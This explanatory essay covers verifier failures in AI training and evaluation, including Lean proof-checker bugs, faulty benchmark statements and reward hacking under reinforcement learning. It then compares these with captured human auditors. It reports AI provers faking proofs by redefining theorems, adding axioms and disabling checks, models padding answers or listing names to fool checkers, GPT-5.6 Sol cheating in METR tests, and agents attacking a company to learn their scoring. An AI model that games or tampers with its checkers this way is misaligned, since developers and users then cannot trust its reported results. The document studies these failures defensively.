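A Lean version of this exercise requires a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some natural number *p*, but omits the condition that *p* is prime and divides 312. An AI system can choose *p* = 1. The subgroup then has only one element, which makes it normal in any group. The kernel will correctly accept this proof, although it doesn't use the number 312. Requiring only that *p* is prime wouldn't fix the statement, because *p* = 5 gives the same one-element subgroup.

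Other mistakes turn a true statement into a false one. In one contest problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version in the benchmark CombiBench allowed the points to coincide. If all 997 are in the same place, there is only one red point, so nobody could have proved that version.

Lean's arithmetic also has traps. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 4 − 24 is 0. One problem asks on which day *t*, from 1 to 6, the quantity *t*² − 12*t* + 180 equals 160. The answer is day 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160, but Lean computes 0 + 180 = 180.

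Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs to look for such faults and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate. Many problems appear in several versions, and one statement can set off several warnings, so neither figure is an error rate. Some warnings are also false alarms. The researchers labelled 55 by hand, and 42 were real.

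The 398 certified defects also vary in kind. Half of them (199) are statements that one benchmark, ProverBench, declares as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A system could cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, but the axiom may be true. The other 199 include 79 statements for which the programs found a counterexample.

Faulty formal statements can raise or lower a benchmark's scores. Two AI provers solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. After the statements were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Repairing statements that were too weak lowered scores. If a benchmark has both kinds of fault, the errors may partly cancel in the average while many individual results remain wrong.

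Sometimes an AI system exposes a bad statement by proving it too easily. Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, settled Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only in a weaker form than Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared. In an earlier version of CombiBench, one problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a model could derive one from the assumptions and ignore the actual question. This counts as gaming the checker, deliberate or not, because it changes neither the checker nor the statement.

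Language models can help find such mismatches, but people still have to judge the results. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

### Proofs of something else, or of nothing

Versions of Lean before 4.20.0 had a bug that let a command for finding a useful next step leave a gap in the proof. If a second error then stopped Lean at the wrong moment, Lean neither sent the theorem to the kernel nor gave its usual warning about the gap. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The kernel never checked these theorems, so the failure was not a mistake in the kernel.

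The researchers conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system earns rewards for accepted proofs, "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs can't show that, since the system may have found the bug by chance. Better evidence comes from LongCat-Flash-Prover, a system built by the Chinese company Meituan.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, describe how the pass rate on training problems shot up around the 80th step of training. Their reward depended on two checks. Lean had to accept the file, and the target theorem had to appear in it unchanged. But the prover could edit everything else in the file, including the definitions that gave the theorem its meaning. The team wrote a stricter check of the whole file and restarted training from step 80. They then tested both systems on 1,024 training problems:

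| Proofs that pass | Old reward (step 100) | Repaired reward (step 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The rest of the file also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |

By the stricter check, 713 of the 999 proofs that earned the old reward were fakes. The system trained with the repaired reward produced far more valid proofs, but it still wrote 203 that would have passed only the old checks. The stricter check was both the new reward and the measure of success, so the table counts any fake it misses as a valid proof.

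The team catalogued nine ways of cheating, which fall into three groups:

- **Changing what the theorem means.** The prover swaps the theorem for an easy one with the same name, redefines a concept in it, alters an earlier definition it relies on, or substitutes its own version of a standard relation such as divisibility.
- **Assuming what it should prove.** The prover adds an axiom, or adds a false premise that applies to the whole file.
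- **Interfering with the check.** The prover makes Lean stop reading early, turns off safety checks, or changes Lean's own syntax and commands.

This is tampering, because the prover alters the statement or the instructions that the checker reads.

Wang and colleagues also found benchmark statements that didn't match the original problems, and replaced them with statements written by their own model. The new statements may well be more accurate, but the team was changing part of the test used to score its own model. Several of the rival scores in the comparison came from other developers' reports, which presumably used the old statements.

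The software around the kernel still has faults. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. According to the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the fault was in a low-level routine for cutting up text, and the kernel's logic was sound. The firm found the fault while testing a code-review method with OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

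Verified programs can fail for similar reasons. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a search for bugs in a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. The search found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One came from a property nobody had thought to specify, and the other was in the runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs need in order to run.

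### A false proof that passed two kernels

The Collatz conjecture is about a rule that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians have worked on it for nearly a century.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

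Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. Every other statement follows from it, so the same fault could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Because of a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory, the kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Ordinary proofs couldn't trigger the bug because the software in front of the kernel would catch the error, so someone had to write a program that sent the definition to the kernel directly.

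Nanoda did check that part of the definition, but it had an unrelated fault, and the disproof exploited both faults. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) are dated the same day. On 22 July they had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) play down the danger of that bug, because exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

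More repairs followed on 21 August. Lean's notes for version 4.33.1 (2026) credit OpenAI's Daniel Selsam with reporting one of the bugs, using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used that bug to build two false proofs.

This run of discoveries probably reflects better searching more than worse programming. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected by the Collatz bug. If that is right, the bug survived for nearly three years after the first stable release in September 2023. Brossard also quotes de Moura, who said in reaction that this "is going to keep happening."

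### How much do the defences help?

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that may be meant to mislead. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true will rarely trigger a kernel bug by accident. But if an AI system earns a reward for each accepted proof, its proofs should be treated as possibly misleading, whether or not anyone would call the system dishonest, because training can reinforce any method that gets proofs accepted.

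A small kernel means fewer lines of code have to be right, but Lean's kernel still has complicated parts. Several of the bugs repaired in July and August involved inductive types, a general way of defining new mathematical objects. The Collatz case prompted the Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, which asks why the kernel has to do so much but concedes that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had bugs that let false proofs through.

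The tool Comparator deals with most of the tricks in the LongCat catalogue. According to Lean's instructions for Comparator, a user supplies one file with the trusted statement and another with the proof. Comparator checks that both files contain the same statement, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Comparator works from an exported copy of the proof, so Hulin's bug didn't affect it. It can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what its author meant, so someone still has to read that statement carefully.

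Restricting which axioms a proof may use stops a prover from assuming its conclusion, and would also prevent it from citing the axioms in ProverBench. It doesn't protect against a faulty kernel, however. Brossard used the Collatz bug to build a "proof" that 0 = 1, and Lean reported that it depended on no axioms.

Comparator also missed the Collatz bug when it used only Lean's own kernel. According to Lean's summary of the kernel fixes, some of the bugs affect Comparator unless the user adds an external checker such as nanoda. The example settings in Comparator's instructions don't enable one.

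A second checker helps only if its faults differ from the first one's. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in 1,000. If the flaws are honest mistakes and the checkers' faults are unrelated, about one flawed proof in a million will pass both. If the second checker shares some of the first one's faults, and so accepts a tenth of the flawed proofs that the first accepts, one in 10,000 will pass both, a hundred times as many.

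Lean's recent bugs include several kinds of overlap:

| Fault in Lean | What happened with other checkers |
|---|---|
| The missing check behind the Collatz "disproof" | Nanoda made the check; lean4lean had the same bug, because its developers had carried over that part of Lean's kernel |
| A faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; Lean's developers believe lean4lean would not |
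| Stored comparisons that made answers depend on the order of the questions | Nanoda rejected both false proofs |
| Memory corruption in Lean's runtime | Nanoda doesn't use the runtime, so it was unaffected |
| Errors in an old arithmetic library | Checkers that don't use the library would catch the false results |

Copied code and shared libraries are easy to find and avoid, but it is harder to rule out that two programmers independently made the same mistake, as may have happened with the test for propositions.

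Even when two checkers' faults are unrelated, using both gives much less protection against someone trying to cheat than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. The cheater only needs to find one fault in each checker and combine them in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did. A second checker is still worth having because it forces the cheater to find another fault, but that work is getting easier now that AI models can do part of it.

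Brossard concludes from the Collatz case that rechecking with nanoda wasn't enough. De Moura replies, in effect, that it would have been enough if people had used the current version. Both are right. The fault that let the proof through had already been fixed, but some users will always run old software.

Lean's developers run a public site where anyone can submit a checker and compare its verdicts with those of others. A disagreement shows that at least one checker is wrong, and can reveal a bug that running either alone would have missed. Public bug reports speed up repairs, but would-be cheats can use them to find faults before everyone has updated. Brossard complains that Lean had no private channel for reporting such faults. A private report would have kept nanoda's fault out of public view while its users updated, but fewer people would have examined it.

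A quick repair doesn't remove the false proofs that a checker has already accepted, but rechecking formal proofs takes fairly little time. The checker "kiota", a recent entry on the public site, took about 37 minutes to check mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, according to Lean's page on it. Mathematicians can run old proofs through a corrected kernel and withdraw any that fail. Developers who have rewarded a system for false proofs that the checker accepted have a harder job, because the system has already learned from them. Wang and colleagues had to restart training from step 80.

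## What do AI systems do to the checkers that train them?

Meituan's prover learned to write fake proofs because its developers rewarded every proof that the checker accepted. The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model writes several answers to a question, and a program marks each one right or wrong, for instance by comparing it with an answer key or running tests on it. Training then makes accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

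The usual algorithm compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and the program accepts two, giving those a reward of 1 and the rest 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the accepted answers are 0.75 above average and the other six are 0.25 below. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to those differences. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it is reinforced as much as the correct one. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

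### Why the same flaw does more harm on hard tasks

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker accepts them all, plus wrong answers equal to 1% of the total. Then 30/31, or 97%, of accepted answers are right. On harder tasks, only 0.1% of answers are correct, but the checker still accepts wrong answers equal to 1% of the total. Now 0.1/1.1, or 9%, of accepted answers are right, and training rewards ten wrong answers for every correct one.

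If training raised the chance of every accepted answer in the same proportion until the checker accepted everything the model produced, the model would be correct on 97% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, but its developers would see a score of 100% on both. They can't train it only on easy tasks, because a model learns nothing from a question it always gets right.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found this pattern in puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker only tests whether the rule gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same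 answer again, so that a real rule would still pass but a list of the old names would fail.

These are the results for GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 250 puzzles at each level (the last column follows from the other two):

| Difficulty | Real rules | Fakes that passed the ordinary checker | Fakes as a share of all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 15% | 17% |
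| Medium | 12% | 59% | 83% |
| Hard | 3% | 74% | 96% |

This is worse than in the arithmetic above, which assumed a fixed rate of false accepts. The full-sized GPT-5 did much better, with four fakes in 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 mini wrote more fakes when given more time to reason, with none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

Helff and colleagues found no fakes from models they classed as trained without RLVR. This comparison is weak, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models known to have used RLVR wrote no fakes either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming check.

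In the first run, the scores from the ordinary check and the renaming check rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the checker, so the ordinary checker caused the fakes. As with Meituan's stricter check, though, the near-zero gap doesn't rule out fakes that the renaming check misses.

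### When correctness falls

The true score in that experiment stopped rising, but in other cases it falls. Researchers had often noticed this before *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it carefully in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so a large "gold" model stood in for people, and smaller models learned to imitate its scores. When a language model was then optimised against one of the smaller models, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For the simplest method, which picks the best of many answers, the gold score followed the formula

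*gold score = d × (α − β × d)*

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and *α* and *β* are constants. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5, and is back to its starting value of zero when *d* is 10. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

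*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when correctness falls under a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let *p* be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Correct answers make up *p* × (1 − *q*) of all answers. If training raises *p* from 40% to 80% and *q* from 25% to 75%, the reward doubles but the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 20%.

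Two things can increase *q*. First, false accepts contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common. Second, whatever makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may favour false accepts even more. In the train puzzles, for example, a habit of going through the trains one by one might help a model find a rule but would help it even more to write a list. This second effect can also work against false accepts.

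In one of the paper's simulations, reward and correctness rose together when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness improved at first and then fell. When half were wrong, it fell from the beginning. The 30% case means a developer who sees correctness improve early on can't assume it will keep improving.

The developer also can't find the problem from the training records alone. Two cases could have the same questions, answers and verdicts, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. No analysis of the records could tell these cases apart, however much the developer logs. Someone who knows the subject could tell them apart by reading the answers, but she would be using knowledge that the checker didn't have.

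Moya and colleagues call this an audit. They tested it on a small language model with a task they had made easy to game. The model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to a rule, but the checker examined only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which the last two digits were correct and the digits before them were wrong. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

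The researchers then audited some or all of the accepted answers during training, revealing the true verdict on each and penalizing the wrong ones. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

A quarter was probably enough because this task had one obvious way to cheat, so correcting some of the copied hints discouraged the rest. A real checker may have many unrelated flaws, some too rare for an audit to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a less encouraging experiment, in which training switched to a fully trusted checker at regular intervals. Using it every ten steps rescued models that had stopped improving. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the models kept writing the phrase that fooled the ordinary checker.

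### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a checker's errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether a model can learn to trigger them. In one study they cover, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Random errors don't reward any particular habit, so they mostly slow learning. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed.

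Checker errors that follow a pattern can be much worse than random ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested deliberate flaws in an arithmetic checker. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the checker accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time.

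Such flaws can arise without anyone planting them. Some developers use a language model as the checker, and these judges can approve an answer that is just a colon. In one training run against a judge that tended to approve similarly empty answers, 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:".

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true quality of an answer can be calculated, while most studies can only estimate it. A set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action depending on ten features, such as the agent's role and the tool it is trying to use. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features decide each case. A language model has to explain the decision, and its true score is highest when it names the features that mattered and no others.

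The team trained copies of the same model for 150 steps against checkers with different flaws. All began with a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs:

| Checker used as the reward | Its own score late in training | True score on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Rewards any features that are enough to settle the decision | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
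| Looks at the decision and ignores the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |

The second checker does not penalize extra features, so the models learned to pad their explanations with them. One explanation listed eight features when three had decided the case. On new cases, this checker gave the first copy a score of 0.940, but its true score was 0.667. The model trained with the third checker learned almost nothing, because nearly every answer contained the right decision and earned the same reward. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards did not differ at all.

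Random misreading did about as much harm as the flaw that rewarded padding. (With ten features, a 15% error rate per feature affects about 80% of answers.) But the misreading checker gave poor scores, which would have alerted a developer, while the checker that rewarded padding gave almost perfect ones. Low scores aren't a reliable sign of harm either. The checker with outdated rules also gave scores that were too low, but its models did as well as those trained on the exact score because it usually ranked the answers in the right order, and training mostly uses the order.

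Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured how often each checker prefers the worse of two explanations, which requires no training. The checker that ignores reasons did so 50% of the time, the same as chance, and the checker that rewards padding did so 21% of the time. This error rate, together with whether the checker scored too generously or too harshly, predicted what kind of failure followed. The language model judge preferred the worse explanation 9% of the time, and the two measures correctly predicted that it would do no harm, although the researchers had informally expected their model to exploit it.

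The test did not predict how bad the damage would be. The flaw that rewards padding lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten runs with different software and settings, some of them with a different model. The team tried several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. All the models were small, so the size of the damage in a leading model is unknown.

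### Testing and repairing a checker before training

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looks for flaws in a checker by feeding it large numbers of deliberately wrong answers, a technique software engineers call fuzzing. He wrote faulty checkers for mathematics, code and commands to other software, and a stricter version of each, and added the repairs one at a time.

The faulty mathematics checker took the first number it found as the answer and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing the numbers more precisely reduced it to zero. The faulty code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. This fell to 26 when it checked what the program returned instead of what it printed, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

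These zeros are limited evidence because Ray wrote both the strict checkers and the wrong answers. He also used simple search programs, rather than training a language model, to show that the faulty checkers were easy to exploit. His tests of existing software are more informative. A program called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, while a stricter one built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. In all ten of math-verify's mistakes, the text contained the right value but no properly marked final answer, which a lenient teacher might have allowed.

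The stricter program didn't lose any correct answers here, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program accepted none of 80 bad commands because it couldn't read any of them. A low rate of false accepts is weak evidence that a checker works unless it also accepts correct answers in the forms people and models use.

Strict checkers can reject many correct answers, which weakens the models they train. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Such a checker may expect "1/2" and reject "0.5". In the same study, correcting these mistakes raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5. Models also learn to work around a strict checker. When one checker rejected correct answers in English, the model it was training began to answer in Chinese.

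If a developer has to choose, rejecting correct answers seems safer than accepting wrong ones. Suppose one checker accepts 40% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and another accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Both have a difference of 30 percentage points, a common measure of how well a checker separates right from wrong. In an experiment with random errors and the same 30-point difference, a model scored 16.0 on code when most errors were false rejections, 14.6 when most were false accepts, and 20.8 when there were no errors. The gap between the two kinds of error is small, but false accepts become far more dangerous when a model can trigger them at will.

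Some repairs to checkers reduce exploits with no measurable loss in performance, while others make the checkers worse. In one set of tasks for AI agents, closing loopholes in the grading cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. That result comes from testing models that had already been trained, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that had trained agents against such graders. In another case, language models wrote extra tests for code tasks with loose checks, and 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the original correct solution.

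Not every weak test needs urgent repair. In one study of programming exercises, weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on better tests, and the model didn't exploit them any further over 800 steps. A developer with limited time should probably look first for checker mistakes a model could trigger with one simple habit, such as a stock phrase or an empty answer.

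A checker needs to be tested again during training, because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi cite a language model judge that, without an answer key, caught 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. Nobody had trained the stronger models to fool the judge, but their mistakes were harder to spot. A developer who tests a checker only on the early model's answers may therefore overestimate how well it will work later.

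### What cheating does to a measurement

Models can also exploit the checkers that people use to evaluate them after training. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

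Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that Sol's measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust.

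Each of these rules can bias the estimate. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for estimating a long time horizon. If Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, as GPT-5 nano seems to have done with the train puzzles, excluding those attempts also makes it look too capable. All three figures count any cheating METR missed as success, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

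METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly better than other leading models at software and research work. It also noted that prompt wording can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different results from the same model and tasks. In July 2026, AI agents in a different evaluation attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored them.

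## When does a checker come to serve those it is meant to check?

Companies and governments often hire and pay the people who judge them. AI models in training don't, though they can still exploit a checker.

An outside auditor who measures a factory's emissions can come to serve the factory without being bribed. If the factory chooses and pays her, she may lose next year's work by reporting a bad reading. The factory may also supply the records she relies on, or have a seat on the committee that sets the emissions limit. She may hope to work for the factory one day. Some judges have a more direct interest, like the UMA voters who bet on the markets they decide.

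In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies or keep out its competitors, and the industry can repay politicians with votes and money. Suppose a rule earns ten firms £1 million each and costs ten million customers £1 each. Every firm has a good reason to lobby for the rule, but hardly any customer would spend an afternoon opposing it to save £1.

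Ratings and audits have a similar imbalance, because an unfavorable verdict usually hurts the person being judged much more than an inflated one hurts any single reader. But a motive and an opportunity don't prove that anyone influenced a verdict. Proving influence requires either records of how someone changed the verdict or a second measurement that the interested party couldn't affect.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

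The best evidence comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards: the state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

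*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants in the control group paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

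- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

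Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants in the old system. The results didn't go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay, so they served as an audit test of the auditors themselves. The first row of this table covers all pollutants, and the others cover particulates, a kind of air pollution:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit: auditors' figure minus rechecks' figure | 29 points | about 5 points |
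| Auditors' readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecks just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while the rechecks found 59% of plants over it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the rechecks' readings did not. If plants had simply been cleaning up only as much as the law required, both sets of readings would have clustered there. Auditors seem to have invented readings that were low enough to pass without looking suspiciously good.

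The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms. This difference also suggests that the extra money didn't improve reporting simply by making the firms better off, since they could have spent it on accurate audits for their clients under the old system.

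About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the four economists' research network, describes a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, but the trial found a clear fall only in water pollution. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

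The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Accurate audits probably gave those plants the most reason to clean up, because the regulator was much more likely to punish them harshly. According to its records, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was over the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

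### What the trial can't separate

Each plant got either all of the changes or none, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the common pool, the higher fee, the rechecks or the accuracy bonus. Someone designing a cheaper scheme would want to know whether rechecks alone would be enough.

Duflo and colleagues think that assigning auditors, paying them enough and rechecking their work depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work despite the rechecks. If auditors were assigned but paid too little to take samples, they would have to lose money or make up the numbers. Without rechecks, auditors could pocket a higher fee instead of spending it on samples.

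Some evidence suggests that the bonus worked. In the first year, reported pollution in the reformed group fell each season, probably because plants were cleaning up. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy began to affect pay. But the researchers also reassigned the auditors that year, and the number of audit firms in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27, so the random assignment of plants doesn't prove that the bonus caused the jump.

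Two years may also be too short to see how auditors adapt. Duflo and colleagues note that the staff who recheck audits might eventually collude with the auditors. Each year, about 30% of plants in the reformed group filed no audit, roughly the same share as under the old system, so better auditors didn't stop plants from avoiding audits.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor the regulator can, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL presents this as a success for the research but gives no figures on the audits' accuracy since then, which can't be known without continued rechecks.

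### Competition among credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The company that issues a bond usually chooses and pays the agency that rates it, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors. Lawmakers and regulators had long wanted more competition in this market, which Moody's and S&P dominated.

Competition among credit rating agencies increased when Fitch grew into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that ratings from Moody's and S&P got worse as Fitch grew. The ratings rose, corresponded less closely to the interest rates investors demanded, and predicted default less accurately.

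Competition among rating agencies tends to serve the borrower, who pays for the rating and wants it to be high, rather than the investor, who wants it to be accurate. A rival can also weaken an agency's reason to protect its reputation by reducing its future profits. Suppose an inflated rating brings in an extra $1 million now, with a 10% chance of a scandal that destroys those profits. If they are worth $15 million, the expected loss is $1.5 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. If competition reduces them to $8 million, the expected loss falls to $0.8 million and inflating the rating becomes more profitable.

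Becker and Milbourn say only that the decline coincided with Fitch's growth, and they offer several possible explanations. Other changes in the bond market could have contributed. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provide more direct evidence on whether it matters who pays. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap was wider where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. We would expect this if payment influences ratings, but companies that bring in more business may also be harder to rate.

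Duflo and colleagues note that recent American history suggests agencies need oversight even in a concentrated market, where having few competitors should give them more reason to guard their reputations.

### How China kept its place in a ranking

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a business. Governments cared a lot about their positions, and they also own and fund the Bank.

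The World Bank found data irregularities in its *Doing Business* reports for 2018 and 2020. It announced corrections for four countries in *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out what had happened. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (2021), Machen, Jones and colleagues reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

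In 2017 the World Bank was asking its members for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's ranking in *Doing Business*. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and the draft of the new one ranked it 85th because countries close to it had improved more. On 16 October a leader of the *Doing Business* team approved the draft for printing.

According to the investigators, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team the next day and told it to work out how China would rank if Hong Kong's data counted towards its score. China would have risen to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this idea for political reasons and asked about using only the better of China's two surveyed cities. That failed because it would have raised other countries' rankings too.

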